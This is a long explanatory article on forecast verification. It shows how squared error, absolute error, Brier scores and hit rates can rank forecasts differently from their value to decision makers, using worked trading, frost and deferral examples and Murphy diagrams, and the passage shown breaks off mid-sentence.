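# When Forecast Accuracy Scores Ignore Direction: How Error Measures Can Mislead People Who Act on a Forecast

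## What accuracy scores measure and what a decision needs

A forecast accuracy score measures how closely a set of forecasts matched what happened. Forecasters use these scores to track their progress and choose between methods. Most common scores average the distances between forecasts and outcomes. But many people use forecasts to choose between two actions. A trader buys if she expects a rise and sells if she expects a fall, and a fruit grower either covers the trees tonight or leaves them uncovered. A forecast close to the outcome can still lead them to the wrong action, and one far from it can lead them to the right one.

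Forecasts come in two main forms. A point forecast is a single number, such as 13 °C for tomorrow. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain. Point forecasts are far more common in some fields. In research on electricity prices, no more than 15% of articles go beyond them, according to *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022).

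### Scores for point forecasts

Write $x_i$ for a forecast, $y_i$ for the outcome and $n$ for the number of forecasts. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared gaps, and the mean absolute error (MAE) averages the gaps with their plus or minus signs removed:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |x_i - y_i|$$

*Forecast verification*, an online guide by the meteorologists of the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives a ten-day example. The forecasts were 5, 10, 9, 15, 22, 13, 17, 17, 19 and 23 °C, and the observed temperatures were −1, 8, 12, 13, 18, 10, 16, 19, 23 and 24 °C. The MAE is 2.8 degrees and the MSE is 10 squared degrees. Because squaring gives large misses more weight, the miss on day one (5 against −1) contributes 36 of the 100 squared degrees of total error.

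Which forecast ranks best can depend on whether it is scored by squared or absolute error, even before anyone uses it to make a decision. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecaster gives the mean of the outcomes she considers possible. Expected absolute error is lowest when she gives the median, the value with half the probability on either side, as Gneiting explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, mostly small with occasional big jumps. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day regardless of the data. The statistician had the lower, and therefore better, squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). If the statistician had known that absolute error would be used, she could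 have given the median and scored 0.86.

An MSE of 10 means little until one knows how hard the temperatures were to forecast. The out-of-sample R² supplies a yardstick by comparing the forecasts with a simple baseline $b_i$, on data that the forecaster did not use to build the method:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - x_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - b_i)^2}$$

If the long-run average temperature is 14 °C, a baseline that forecasts 14 every day has an MSE of 50.8 over those ten days, and the R² of the real forecasts is 1 − 10/50.8, or about 0.80. An R² of zero means the forecasts did no better than the baseline, and a negative R² means they did worse. Researchers do not agree on one baseline, so an R² is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated. For stock returns, *Non-Stationary Dividend-Price Ratios* (2019) uses the average of past returns, while *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) uses zero.

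The hit rate, or directional accuracy, drops distance altogether. It is the share of forecasts whose direction was right:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{forecasts with the right direction}}{\text{all forecasts}}$$

The forecasts correctly predicted whether the temperature would rise or fall from the previous day's reading on seven of the last nine days. On the other two days, the forecast equalled the previous reading and the temperature rose, so the hit rate is 78% if a forecast of "no change" counts as a miss. Getting the direction right counts the same whether the temperature changes a little or a lot. Meteorologists also use "hit rate" to mean the share of events, such as rainy days, that were forecast.

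### Scores for probabilities

For probability forecasts the standard magnitude score is the Brier score. Code the outcome $o_i$ as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and average the squared gaps between it and the stated probability $p_i$:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (p_i - o_i)^2$$

The modern Brier score for a yes/no event is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain therefore scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. In his example of ten forecasts and three rainy days, the forecasts score 0.095 on the modern scale, while forecasting 30% every time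 would score 0.21.

Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by writing down something other than what she thought. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is $q$ and reports $p$. Her expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on her report, and the squared term vanishes only when $p = q$. With a belief of 70%, an honest report gives an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability she believes. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The absolute gap between probability and outcome is not proper, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest report and 0.30 from a report of 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,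 and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, with higher better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most later work reverses this, so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

A proper score protects honesty. Whether the honest forecast is any use to a particular person is a separate matter.

### Near and Far

A price makes five moves: +1, +1, −1, +2 and −2. One forecaster, Near, predicts −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. Another, Far, predicts +4, +4, −4, +5 and −5. Near misses by 1.1 three times and by 2.1 twice, for an MSE of (3 × 1.21 + 2 × 4.41)/5 = 2.49. Far misses by 3 every time, for an MSE of 9.

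Suppose Near and Far each have a customer who buys one unit when the forecast is above zero and sells one unit when it is below. Near's customer sells before every rise and buys before every fall, and loses 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 points. Far's customer makes the opposite trades and gains 7 points.

| Forecast | MSE | MAE | R² against no change | Hit rate | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
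| Near | 2.49 | 1.5 | −0.13 | 0% | −7 |
| Far | 9 | 3 | −3.09 | 100% | +7 |
| Far × 0.3 | 0.124 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 100% | +7 |
| No change | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0 | no calls | 0 |

Expanding the square shows where the MSE figures come from:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{mean}(y^2) - 2\,\text{mean}(xy) + \text{mean}(x^2)$$

The mean of $y^2$ is 2.2 for every forecaster. Direction affects the error through the product $xy$, which is positive when forecast and outcome point the same way. Near's mean squared error is 2.2 + 0.28 + 0.01. He got the direction wrong all five times, but his forecasts are so small that this adds only 0.28. Far's error is 2.2 − 12.8 + 19.6. Direction lowers it by 12.8, but the size of the forecasts adds 19.6.

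Errors in size are easy to correct. Multiplying all of Far's forecasts by 0.3 gives +1.2, +1.2, −1.2, +1.5 and −1.5. The MSE drops from 9 to 0.124, and the customer still makes the same five trades and gains the same 7 points. Multiplying Near's forecasts by any positive number leaves his MSE above 2.2, the MSE of a no-change forecast.

Near's R² also shows how the choice of baseline can mislead. Against a forecast of no change, it is −0.13, which correctly indicates a poor forecast. But suppose the price had risen by 1 on average in the past and the evaluator uses that average as the baseline. Forecasting +1 every time has an MSE of 2.8, so Near's R² becomes +0.11. He beats this baseline but still loses money on every trade, while a customer who bought each time would have gained 1 point.

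The Economics Network's teaching case *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives a more extreme example. A variable rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5 (MSE 1) and the other a rise of 100.5 (MSE 10,000), but only the second forecast would lead an investor to take the right position. The case also applies the Pesaran–Timmermann test, which checks whether a forecast predicts direction better than chance, to two forecasts of an artificial series of 100 observations. The forecast with an MSE of 11 had a test statistic of 0.75, well within the range expected by chance, while the one with an MSE of about 44,600 had a statistic of 10.05, far outside that range.

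MSE is still a useful score when the size of the error matters. A warehouse manager who orders stock to match the predicted change in demand would be off by 3 units every time with Far's forecasts, twice Near's average miss. Near's forecasts are also informative in a sense. A customer who takes them at face value loses 7 points, but one who had noticed that Near is always wrong about direction could do the opposite and gain 7.

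### Three meanings of "sign"

Discussions of forecast direction easily go wrong because "sign" can refer to three different things. The three meanings differ on day six of the temperature record, when the forecast was 13 °C, the reading was 10 °C, and the previous day's reading was 18 °C.

The forecast correctly predicted that the temperature would fall from 18 °C, but it predicted 13 °C and the outcome was 10 °C. The error, forecast minus outcome, was +3 °C, meaning the forecast was too warm. A gardener who brings her seedlings indoors whenever she expects less than 12 °C would have left them out in the cold.

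Direction of change is a special case of the threshold, with the threshold set at today's value. The general case is needed for betting, where a forecast's direction depends on the price the user faces. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a 60% forecast is a reason to buy at 50 cents and to sell at 70 cents.

The sign of the error is the kind of direction that standard guides mention. *Forecast verification* lists it as a limitation of MAE that the score does not show whether forecasts ran high or low. The mean error, which keeps the pluses and minuses, does show this. For the ten temperatures it is +0.8 °C, so the forecasts were slightly warm on average. It would not have helped Near's customer, because Near also looks better on that measure, with a mean error of −0.22 against Far's +0.6. Yet the sign of an error can matter a great deal close to a threshold. A forecast of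 7 °C on day six would have had the same squared error as the forecast of 13 °C, but the gardener would have brought the seedlings in.

### Quality and value

Meteorologists have long known about this problem. Brier opened his 1950 paper with a long-standing complaint about forecast verification, that the best forecasts by the official score "may not be the most useful forecasts". Most people now use the terms that the meteorologist Allan Murphy set out in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which separates three kinds of goodness. Consistency, which proper scoring rules protect, is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and outcomes. Value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts. Brooks and Doswell (1996) described value as the benefits "(or losses)" to users. Losses matter here because Near's customer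 would have done better with no forecast at all.

A high-quality forecast can have little value, and a low-quality forecast can be valuable. *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but provides no new information. It also describes a weather model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate that forecast poorly, but it could still be very useful to somebody deciding whether to issue a public warning. Murphy noted that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear and may not be monotonic, so value could fall while a measure of quality improves.

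*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared the European weather centre's conventional forecasting system with a machine-learning model, ArchesWeatherGen, on decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power. Performance on forecast scores did not reliably carry over to the decisions, and the better model could change even between similar tasks. In the frost task, a grower pays one cost for leaving plants unprotected in a freeze and another for protecting them needlessly. Greater accuracy far from the critical temperature doesn't help this grower, because no plausible error there would change what she does. Raeth and Ludwig found no published costs, so they invented plausible ones, and they assumed that users respond optimally. Their results therefore show which model would serve such users better, but don't measure what real growers gained. *When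 better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) gives a similar reason why a 4% improvement in MAE may not improve traffic-light control, which is that the forecasts may not improve at the two junctions where the controller had a real choice.

Accuracy and usefulness are still related, and a forecast of higher quality in Murphy's sense will often be more valuable too. Squared error amounts to an average over many possible thresholds, so it can be a fair guide for a varied group of users but a poor one for a single user with a single threshold. A person choosing between two forecasts needs to know when the ranking by quality differs from the ranking by value.

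## What squared error and the Brier score average over

Suppose someone can buy an asset at a fixed price $t$ and will later learn what it is worth, $y$. She has a forecast $x$ of its worth and buys if $x$ is above $t$. If $x$ and $y$ are both above the price, she buys and makes a profit. If both are below it, she stays out and avoids a loss. She goes wrong only when the forecast falls on one side of the price and the outcome on the other. Then she either overpays by $t-y$ or misses a gain of $y-t$. In both cases she ends up $|y-t|$ worse off than a buyer who knew the outcome in advance:

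$$L_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} |y-t| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the threshold loss, which statisticians call an elementary score. It depends on how far the outcome is from the threshold, but not on how far the forecast is. With a price of 10 and an outcome of 12, she loses 2 points if the forecast is 9 or −100, and nothing if it is 50.

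### From one threshold to squared error

Now imagine one such buyer for every possible price, all using the same forecast. If the forecast is too low, only the buyers with prices between $x$ and $y$ make a mistake, and each misses a gain of $y-t$. Together they lose

$$\int_x^y (y-t)\,dt = \frac{(y-x)^2}{2}$$

If the forecast is too high, the buyers with prices between $y$ and $x$ each overpay by $t-y$, and the total is again $(x-y)^2/2$. Squared error is therefore twice the threshold loss added up over all thresholds, with the same weight on each. If the forecast is 9 and the outcome is 12, the buyer at 9 misses a gain of 3, the buyer at 10 a gain of 2 and the buyer at 11 a gain of 1. The losses over all prices from 9 to 12 total 4.5, half the squared error of 9.

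Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) proved in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that, under mild conditions, every score that rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean is a weighted sum of threshold losses. The scores differ only in their weights. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. Another family of scores puts a weight of $e^{at}$ on threshold $t$, so a positive $a$ makes mistakes at high thresholds count for more.

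The mean suits the buyer only if equal gains and losses matter equally to her. Ehm and colleagues give the example of an investor who pays 50% tax on profits and cannot deduct losses. She should invest only if her expected gain before tax is more than twice her expected loss, so she needs a more cautious number than the mean.

The customers of Near and Far use only one threshold, $t=0$. When the forecast has the wrong direction, a customer loses $|y|$ instead of gaining it, a difference of twice the threshold loss. Over the five price moves, the threshold losses at zero total 7 for Near and 0 for Far, so their customers' profits differ by 14 points. Squared error also counts the thresholds at 3 and −4, where these traders make no decisions.

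### Warnings and the Brier score

Meteorologists reached the same kind of result earlier by studying warnings. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces their cost-loss model back to 1922. In this model, a user loses an amount $L$ if bad weather arrives and she has not prepared, but she can prevent the loss by paying $C$ beforehand. If the chance of bad weather is $p$, doing nothing costs her $pL$ on average, so she should prepare when $pL > C$, or $p > C/L$. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss. The user should take them whenever the forecast probability is above 10%, although on most such occasions the bad weather will not come.

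Set $L$ to 1 and write $c$ for the cost of preparing. With hindsight, the user can make two kinds of mistake. If the event happens and she had not prepared, she loses 1 when she could have paid $c$, so the mistake costs her $1-c$. If she prepares and nothing happens, she has wasted $c$. Now let users with every $c$ from 0 to 1 follow the same forecast $p$. If the event happens, the users with $c$ above $p$ were unprepared. If it does not, the users with $c$ below $p$ prepared for nothing. Their losses add up to

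$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \quad \text{(event)} \qquad\qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2} \quad \text{(no event)}$$

Each of these sums is half the Brier score. Because $c$ runs over an interval of length one, each sum is also an average, so the Brier score is twice the average loss of a population of users whose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Allan Murphy published the link between the Brier score and these users in 1966. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a general form for proper scoring rules in the same year, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) credits the theorem to them. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gave one method of comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. Ehm and colleagues showed that the same theorem covers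 both probabilities and ordinary point forecasts.

The forecaster with the better Brier score can be the less useful one to someone acting on the forecast. For example, two forecasters, Bold and Flat, each give the chance of frost for ten nights, and frost occurs on two of them. Bold says 100% on one of the frosty nights and 0% on the other nine nights, so Bold misses one frost completely. Flat says 20% every night. Bold's Brier score is 0.10 and Flat's is 0.16, so Bold is more accurate.

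Suppose a fruit grower can protect her trees for 5% of what a frost would cost her. If she follows Bold, she leaves the trees unprotected on one frosty night and loses 0.95. If she follows Flat, she protects them every night, wastes 0.05 on each of the eight mild nights and loses 0.40. Flat, the less accurate forecaster, is better for her and for everyone else whose $c$ is below one ninth, while Bold is better for anyone with a higher $c$.

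### Which users the average represents

Assuming an even spread of users is mathematically convenient, but real users seem to have mostly low values of $C/L$. Richardson collected estimates from published studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All of these lie in the lowest eighth of the range, yet half of the Brier score's weight goes to users whose protection would cost more than half the possible loss. In *One Curve, Different Weights*, Baranovski (2026) similarly points out that the Brier score counts thresholds of 5% and 90% equally, even for a person who uses only one of them.

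The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a forecast lowers the Brier score compared with always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. It also equals the money that users with evenly spread values of $C/L$ would save by using the forecast, as a share of what they would save with perfect forecasts. Richardson examined the European weather centre's (ECMWF) five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. Users whose $C/L$ was close to 0.02 got about 60% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but the Brier skill score was only 0.06, so someone reading only that score would have thought the forecasts nearly worthless.

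The choice of score can also affect how a forecasting system is built. ECMWF runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting points and takes the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. Using more than 30 to 50 runs improves the Brier skill score only a little. When Richardson gave more weight to users with low $C/L$ and looked at a rare event, several hundred runs could still bring improvements. The calculation was idealised and assumed perfectly calibrated forecasts.

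The Brier score deals with one event, such as more than 5 mm of rain. Palmer and Richardson average the skill over all possible rainfall amounts, weighting each by how often it occurs, which gives the continuous ranked probability skill score, one of ECMWF's main measures. This score therefore averages over users who worry about different amounts of rain as well as users with different costs. In their example, perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, so a score of 0.2 would mean a saving of €20 billion. That conversion holds only if users are spread evenly, as the model assumes.

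Other proper scores represent other populations. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives this score's weight on threshold $c$ as $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A 5% threshold gets about five times the weight of a 50% threshold. The logarithmic score reverses the ranking of the frost forecasters. Bold gave no chance to a frost that happened, so his score is infinitely bad, while Flat's average is 0.50. Both scores are proper, and an analyst who knows her users can choose other weights to suit them.

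### Murphy diagrams

One can plot the average threshold loss against the threshold, with one curve for each forecaster, instead of choosing weights. Ehm and colleagues named this plot the Murphy diagram, after Murphy's similar plots for weather warnings. The area under a curve is half the MSE, or half the Brier score for probabilities. A user finds her threshold on the horizontal axis and picks the forecaster whose curve is lowest there.

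For Near and Far, the total loss over the five price moves is as follows:

| Threshold | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Far | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Far is better for thresholds between −1.5 and about 1.3, and Near is better outside that range, until the thresholds are so extreme that neither makes mistakes. A customer who must pay 3 points in fees to buy would have a threshold of 3, because she profits only from a larger rise. If she followed Far, she would buy three times, for gains of 1, 1 and 2, and lose 5 points after fees. If she followed Near, she would never buy, because it never predicts a rise above 3. Near has the lower MSE because Far does worse over a wide range of thresholds, although none of them matter to a trader whose threshold is zero.

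Two forecasts can have the same MSE and still suit different people. Ehm and colleagues describe an outcome that is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$ and random noise, each with mean zero and variance 1. One forecaster always predicts zero. Another knows $\mu$ but adds or subtracts 1 at random. Both have an expected squared error of 2. At a threshold of 0, the forecaster who knows $\mu$ has an expected loss of 0.32, against 0.56 for the one who always predicts zero. At a threshold of 2, the forecaster who knows $\mu$ does worse, with 0.087 against 0.050, because the random errors sometimes lead people to act when they shouldn't.

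Curves cross in real data too. Ehm and colleagues compared US inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Michigan Survey of Consumers for 129 quarters between 1982 and 2014. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers did better at high ones, probably because inflation was often high until 1992 and the consumers' higher forecasts came closer to it. However, the uncertainty was too large to rule out a tie at any threshold.

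Medical researchers use almost the same plot to judge models that predict a patient's risk of disease. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes it as the Brier curve, scaled so that the area under it equals the full Brier score. The plot also helps show the thresholds at which poor calibration worsens the score. A forecaster is poorly calibrated when events do not happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Frost came on one of the nine nights when Bold said 0%. If he had said 11% on those nights, his curve would have dropped at thresholds below 11% and stayed the same everywhere else.

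### Three users of one forecast

So far each user has chosen between two actions. Many can also choose how large an action to take, and this changes which score is right for them. For example, three people might trade on the same forecast $x$ of a price change $y$.

The sign trader buys one unit when the forecast is positive and sells one when it is negative, as the customers of Near and Far did. She can lose money even when the forecast's MSE is much lower than that of a no-change forecast. Suppose the price moves by +2, −1, −1 and −1 and the forecasts are +2, +0.1, +0.1 and +0.1. The MSE is 0.91, against 1.75 for a no-change forecast, so R² is 0.48. But the sign trader buys all four times, gaining 2 and then losing 3, for a net loss of 1.

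The proportional trader buys $x$ units, or sells if $x$ is negative. Her profit is $xy$, and rearranging the earlier expansion of squared error gives

$$2xy = \left[\,y^2 - (x-y)^2\,\right] + x^2$$

After averaging, the bracket is the MSE of the no-change forecast minus the MSE of $x$. If $x$ has the lower MSE, the bracket is positive, and since $x^2$ is never negative, she makes a profit before trading costs. In the four-move example she makes 3.7 points, because she bets heavily on the big rise and very little on the small falls.

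A forecast can also earn her money when its MSE is higher than that of a no-change forecast, as long as the average of $x^2$ is larger than the difference. Far's MSE is 6.8 higher, but his squared forecasts average 19.6, so her profit is $(19.6-6.8)/2 = 6.4$ points per move. The same algebra applies to a bettor who stakes in proportion to the gap between her probability and the market price.

The mean-variance investor also cares about risk. If she holds $w$ units, her utility is her expected return minus a penalty for variance, $w\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma w^2\sigma^2$. Here $\mu$ is the true expected return, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\gamma$ measures how much she dislikes risk. The best holding would be $\mu/(\gamma\sigma^2)$. She does not know $\mu$, so she uses the forecast and holds $x/(\gamma\sigma^2)$. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) uses this rule with $\gamma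 = 1$, following earlier work by Campbell and Thompson. Putting her holding into the utility formula gives

$$\frac{x\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2} - \frac{x^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu^2 - (x-\mu)^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}$$

The forecast affects the investor's result only through $(x-\mu)^2$, so the investor wants the forecast that makes this term smallest. Nobody observes $\mu$, but the expected squared gap between $x$ and the actual return is $(x-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every forecaster, MSE will rank them correctly for this investor given enough data.

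The result assumes a constant variance. If the variance changes over time, a given error costs her more in calm periods, when she takes larger positions, so the right score divides each squared error by the variance at that time.

The table shows the average result per move for each of the three users with the five-move forecasts. For the last column, we assume that the five moves are the true expected returns and that $\gamma\sigma^2$ is 1.

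| Forecast | MSE | Sign trader's profit | Proportional trader's profit | Mean-variance investor's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.49 | −1.4 | −0.14 | −0.145 |
| Far | 9 | +1.4 | +6.4 | −3.4 |
| Far × 0.3 | 0.124 | +1.4 | +1.92 | +1.038 |
| No change | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column ranks the forecasts in the same order as the MSE. The mean-variance investor does worse with Far than with Near, even though Far always has the right direction, because she takes positions of 4 and 5 units where 1 and 2 would have been best. The proportional trader ignores risk and earns the most from Far, because Far's large forecasts make her bet more. Both are acting reasonably given their goals.

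### When the ranking cannot mislead

If one forecaster's curve on the Murphy diagram is never above the other's, no user who acts on a threshold does better with the other forecaster. Statisticians say that the forecaster with the lower curve dominates. *Murphy Diagrams* (Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues, 2017) defines dominance as having an expected score at least as good under every score in a given class. MSE and all other scores that reward reporting the mean are weighted sums of threshold losses, so a forecaster who does at least as well at each threshold also does at least as well on all these scores. Far × 0.3 dominates both Near and the no-change forecast.

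A lower MSE does not imply dominance, but dominance is easy to check. In a given data set, the only thresholds that need testing are the values that either forecaster gave and the limit just below each value. Ehm and colleagues checked ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events, using artificial data modelled on a real forecasting project. Only three of the 45 pairs showed dominance. The forecaster who was best over a wide range of thresholds still scored worse than each of four others at some thresholds.

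Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 that if two forecasters each give the true probability or mean given their own information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one dominates. In the frost example, Flat is calibrated because he says 20% every night and frost comes on 20% of nights. Bold knows more but misuses what he knows. If he said 11% (exactly one ninth) on the nights he now calls safe, he would be calibrated too. The fruit grower would then protect her trees every night and lose 0.40, the same as with Flat. Users with $c$ above one ninth would do better with Bold, and nobody would do worse.

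Both conditions matter. Suppose five of ten nights are frosty. One forecaster can identify two nights that are certain to be mild, so she gives a 0% chance of frost on those and 62.5% on the other eight. Another can identify three nights that are certain to be frosty, so he gives 100% on those and about 29% on the other seven. Both are perfectly calibrated, but each knows something the other doesn't. His Brier score is better, at 0.14 against 0.19. A grower with a protection cost of 0.1 should still prefer the first forecaster, because the grower would waste money on three nights using her forecasts and on five using his.

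Real forecasters are rarely ideal, and they usually have different information, though sometimes one comes close to knowing everything the other knows and more. Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of whether the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, over 186 quarters. A survey of professional forecasters had a lower loss than a statistical model at every threshold. The model used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, while the professionals could also see news that came out during the quarter. Even here, the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain only at low thresholds.

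A curve that is lower in a small sample may be lower only by chance. Ziegel and colleagues propose a test that randomly swaps the labels of the two methods many times to see how large a gap would arise if they were equally good. The test covers many thresholds at once and corrects for the gaps that some will show by luck.

### Averaging two probabilities from a language model

Chen and Li's *Probability Contracts* (September 2026) tested how far a guaranteed improvement in the Brier score carries over to decisions. They built 1,000 small artificial problems for which they could calculate the exact probability of an event. They then put the same question to language models in two ways, asking for the probability directly or asking the model to divide probability between two options. The answers should have matched but often did not. In one case the true probability was 69%, but Jev, a commercial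 decision service, gave 84% when asked directly and 97% when asked to divide probability between the two options.

Chen and Li then used the probabilities to choose between answering yes, answering no and deferring, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller penalty $c$ for deferring. The best rule is to answer no if the probability is at most $c$, answer yes if it is at least $1-c$, and defer otherwise. With $c = 0.10$, Jev's 84% led to deferral, with a penalty of 0.10. The 97% led to an answer of yes, which had a 31% chance of being wrong.

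An obvious remedy is to average the two probabilities, $p$ and $p'$. The squared error of the average is lower than the average of the two squared errors by exactly $(p-p')^2/4$, so averaging always gives a better expected Brier score than picking one of the two at random, unless they are equal. A user who can defer at cost $c$ has two thresholds, $c$ and $1-c$, and her loss is the sum of the threshold losses at both. The expected Brier score is the average of her expected loss over all values of $c$ from 0 to ½. Averaging the probabilities is therefore guaranteed to reduce her expected loss averaged over deferral costs, but not necessarily her expected loss at any particular cost.

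A case based on Chen and Li's algebra shows how averaging can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the loss from deferring is 0.20, the true probability is 15%, and the two stated probabilities are 15% and 35%. Answering no is the best choice, with an expected loss of 0.15. Someone who picks one of the stated probabilities at random answers no half the time and defers the other half, for an expected loss of 0.175. Someone who uses their average, 25%, always defers and loses 0.20. The average is closer to the truth than 35% is, but both are above the 20% threshold for deferring, while the true probability is below it.

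Chen and Li compared averaging with random picking for four models at five deferral costs, from 0.02 to 0.40. Averaging increased the loss in 3 of the 20 combinations, by only about 0.002 to 0.004. The three were Kev, an open model built for making decisions, at a cost of 0.20, and two versions of the small language model Qwen3.5-4B at 0.40. In all three cases, deferring every time was better than either method, so a sensible user would have ignored the probabilities anyway. At a cost of 0.10, averaging reduced the loss for three of the models, including a drop from 0.244 to 0.191 for one version of Qwen.

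Chen and Li later repeated the comparison at 99 deferral costs. For every model, averaging was better at some costs and worse at others. At 25 points, averaging was worse even though both methods beat always deferring, but none of those differences was large enough to rule out chance. The study therefore shows that the Brier guarantee can fail at particular costs, but not whether it fails often when the probabilities are good enough to use.

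The reversal was much larger in a smaller test in the same paper. Chen and Li compared the probabilities Qwen3.5-4B gave immediately with those it gave after reasoning at length, using 12 to 15 problems for each of five question types. Reasoning improved the average Brier score for all five types. At a deferral cost of 0.10, it made the decisions worse for all five, because the model's probabilities became extreme enough to trigger an answer every time, while its immediate probabilities mostly led to deferral. At a deferral cost of 0.40, reasoning made the decisions better for all five.

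## Interest-rate forecasts sold to firms

In the 1980s, American firms could pay economists for interest-rate forecasts or assume for free that rates would stay the same, which was about as accurate. *Survey vs Market Expectations of Treasury Bill Yields* (Chan, 2002) reproduces a 1987 comparison by Belongia of forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate, which the US government pays on short-term borrowing. Between June 1982 and December 1986, economists' average forecast six months ahead had a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of 1.89 percentage points, compared with 1.86 for the no-change forecast.

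Economists were puzzled that profit-seeking firms kept buying interest-rate forecasts. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, proposed that firms buy forecasts to make money, and that the usual error statistics may have little to do with how much money a forecast makes.

### Trading on the forecasts

Leitch and Tanner compared seven ways of forecasting the Treasury bill rate one to nine months ahead, from January 1982 to December 1987. These included a commercial service, a survey average, a statistical model of past rates, and the rates implied by futures prices. They also included two free rules, one predicting that rates would not change and the other that last month's change would continue.

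They then calculated what a trader would have earned by buying or selling one Treasury bill futures contract on each forecast. A futures contract fixes a price today for a bill delivered later, so it implies an interest rate for that later date. The contract's price rises when that rate falls, and each change of 0.01 percentage points in the rate is worth $25 per contract.

Chan lists the four trading rules they used, which can lead to opposite trades. Suppose the rate is 8% today, the futures price implies 8.5% in six months, and a forecaster correctly predicts 8.2%. The table shows what each rule earns if the trader holds the contract until it settles.

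| Trading rule | Trade | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sell if the forecast is for rates to rise, buy if it is for them to fall | Sell | −$750 |
| The same, but stay out if the forecast is for no change | Sell | −$750 |
| Trade only if the forecast and the futures price point in opposite directions | None | 0 |
| Sell if the forecast is above the rate implied by the futures price, buy if it is below | Buy | +$750 |

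The forecast had no error and correctly predicted a rise, yet two of the rules lose money on it because rates rose by less than the futures price already implied. For someone trading futures, the relevant threshold is the implied rate of 8.5%, not today's 8%.

Leitch and Tanner found that profits were only very weakly related to the two usual error statistics, RMSE and mean absolute error. Larger errors often went with larger profits, as Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) note in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*. Directional accuracy, however, was strongly correlated with profits. Leitch and Tanner concluded that, if these results held up, least-squares regression, which fits a model by minimising squared errors, might be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour.

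None of this showed that the forecasts were worth what firms paid for them. According to Chan, the no-change forecast broke even on average over the six years, while the survey forecasts lost $3,262.

### Why hits and profits go together

Some of this pattern would appear even if nobody could forecast. Acar (1993), in *Economic evaluation of financial forecasting*, studied a price that moves at random with no trend, so that every trading rule has an expected profit of zero. He calculated how closely the profit on a single trade would correlate with the accuracy of its forecast.

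The correlation between profit and getting the direction right is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, whatever the forecasting method. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, since for a trader who always buys or sells one unit, profits differ from the count of correct calls only because some moves are larger than others.

The correlation with squared error is weaker, and it depends on how large the forecasts are. If $v$ is the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the price moves, then

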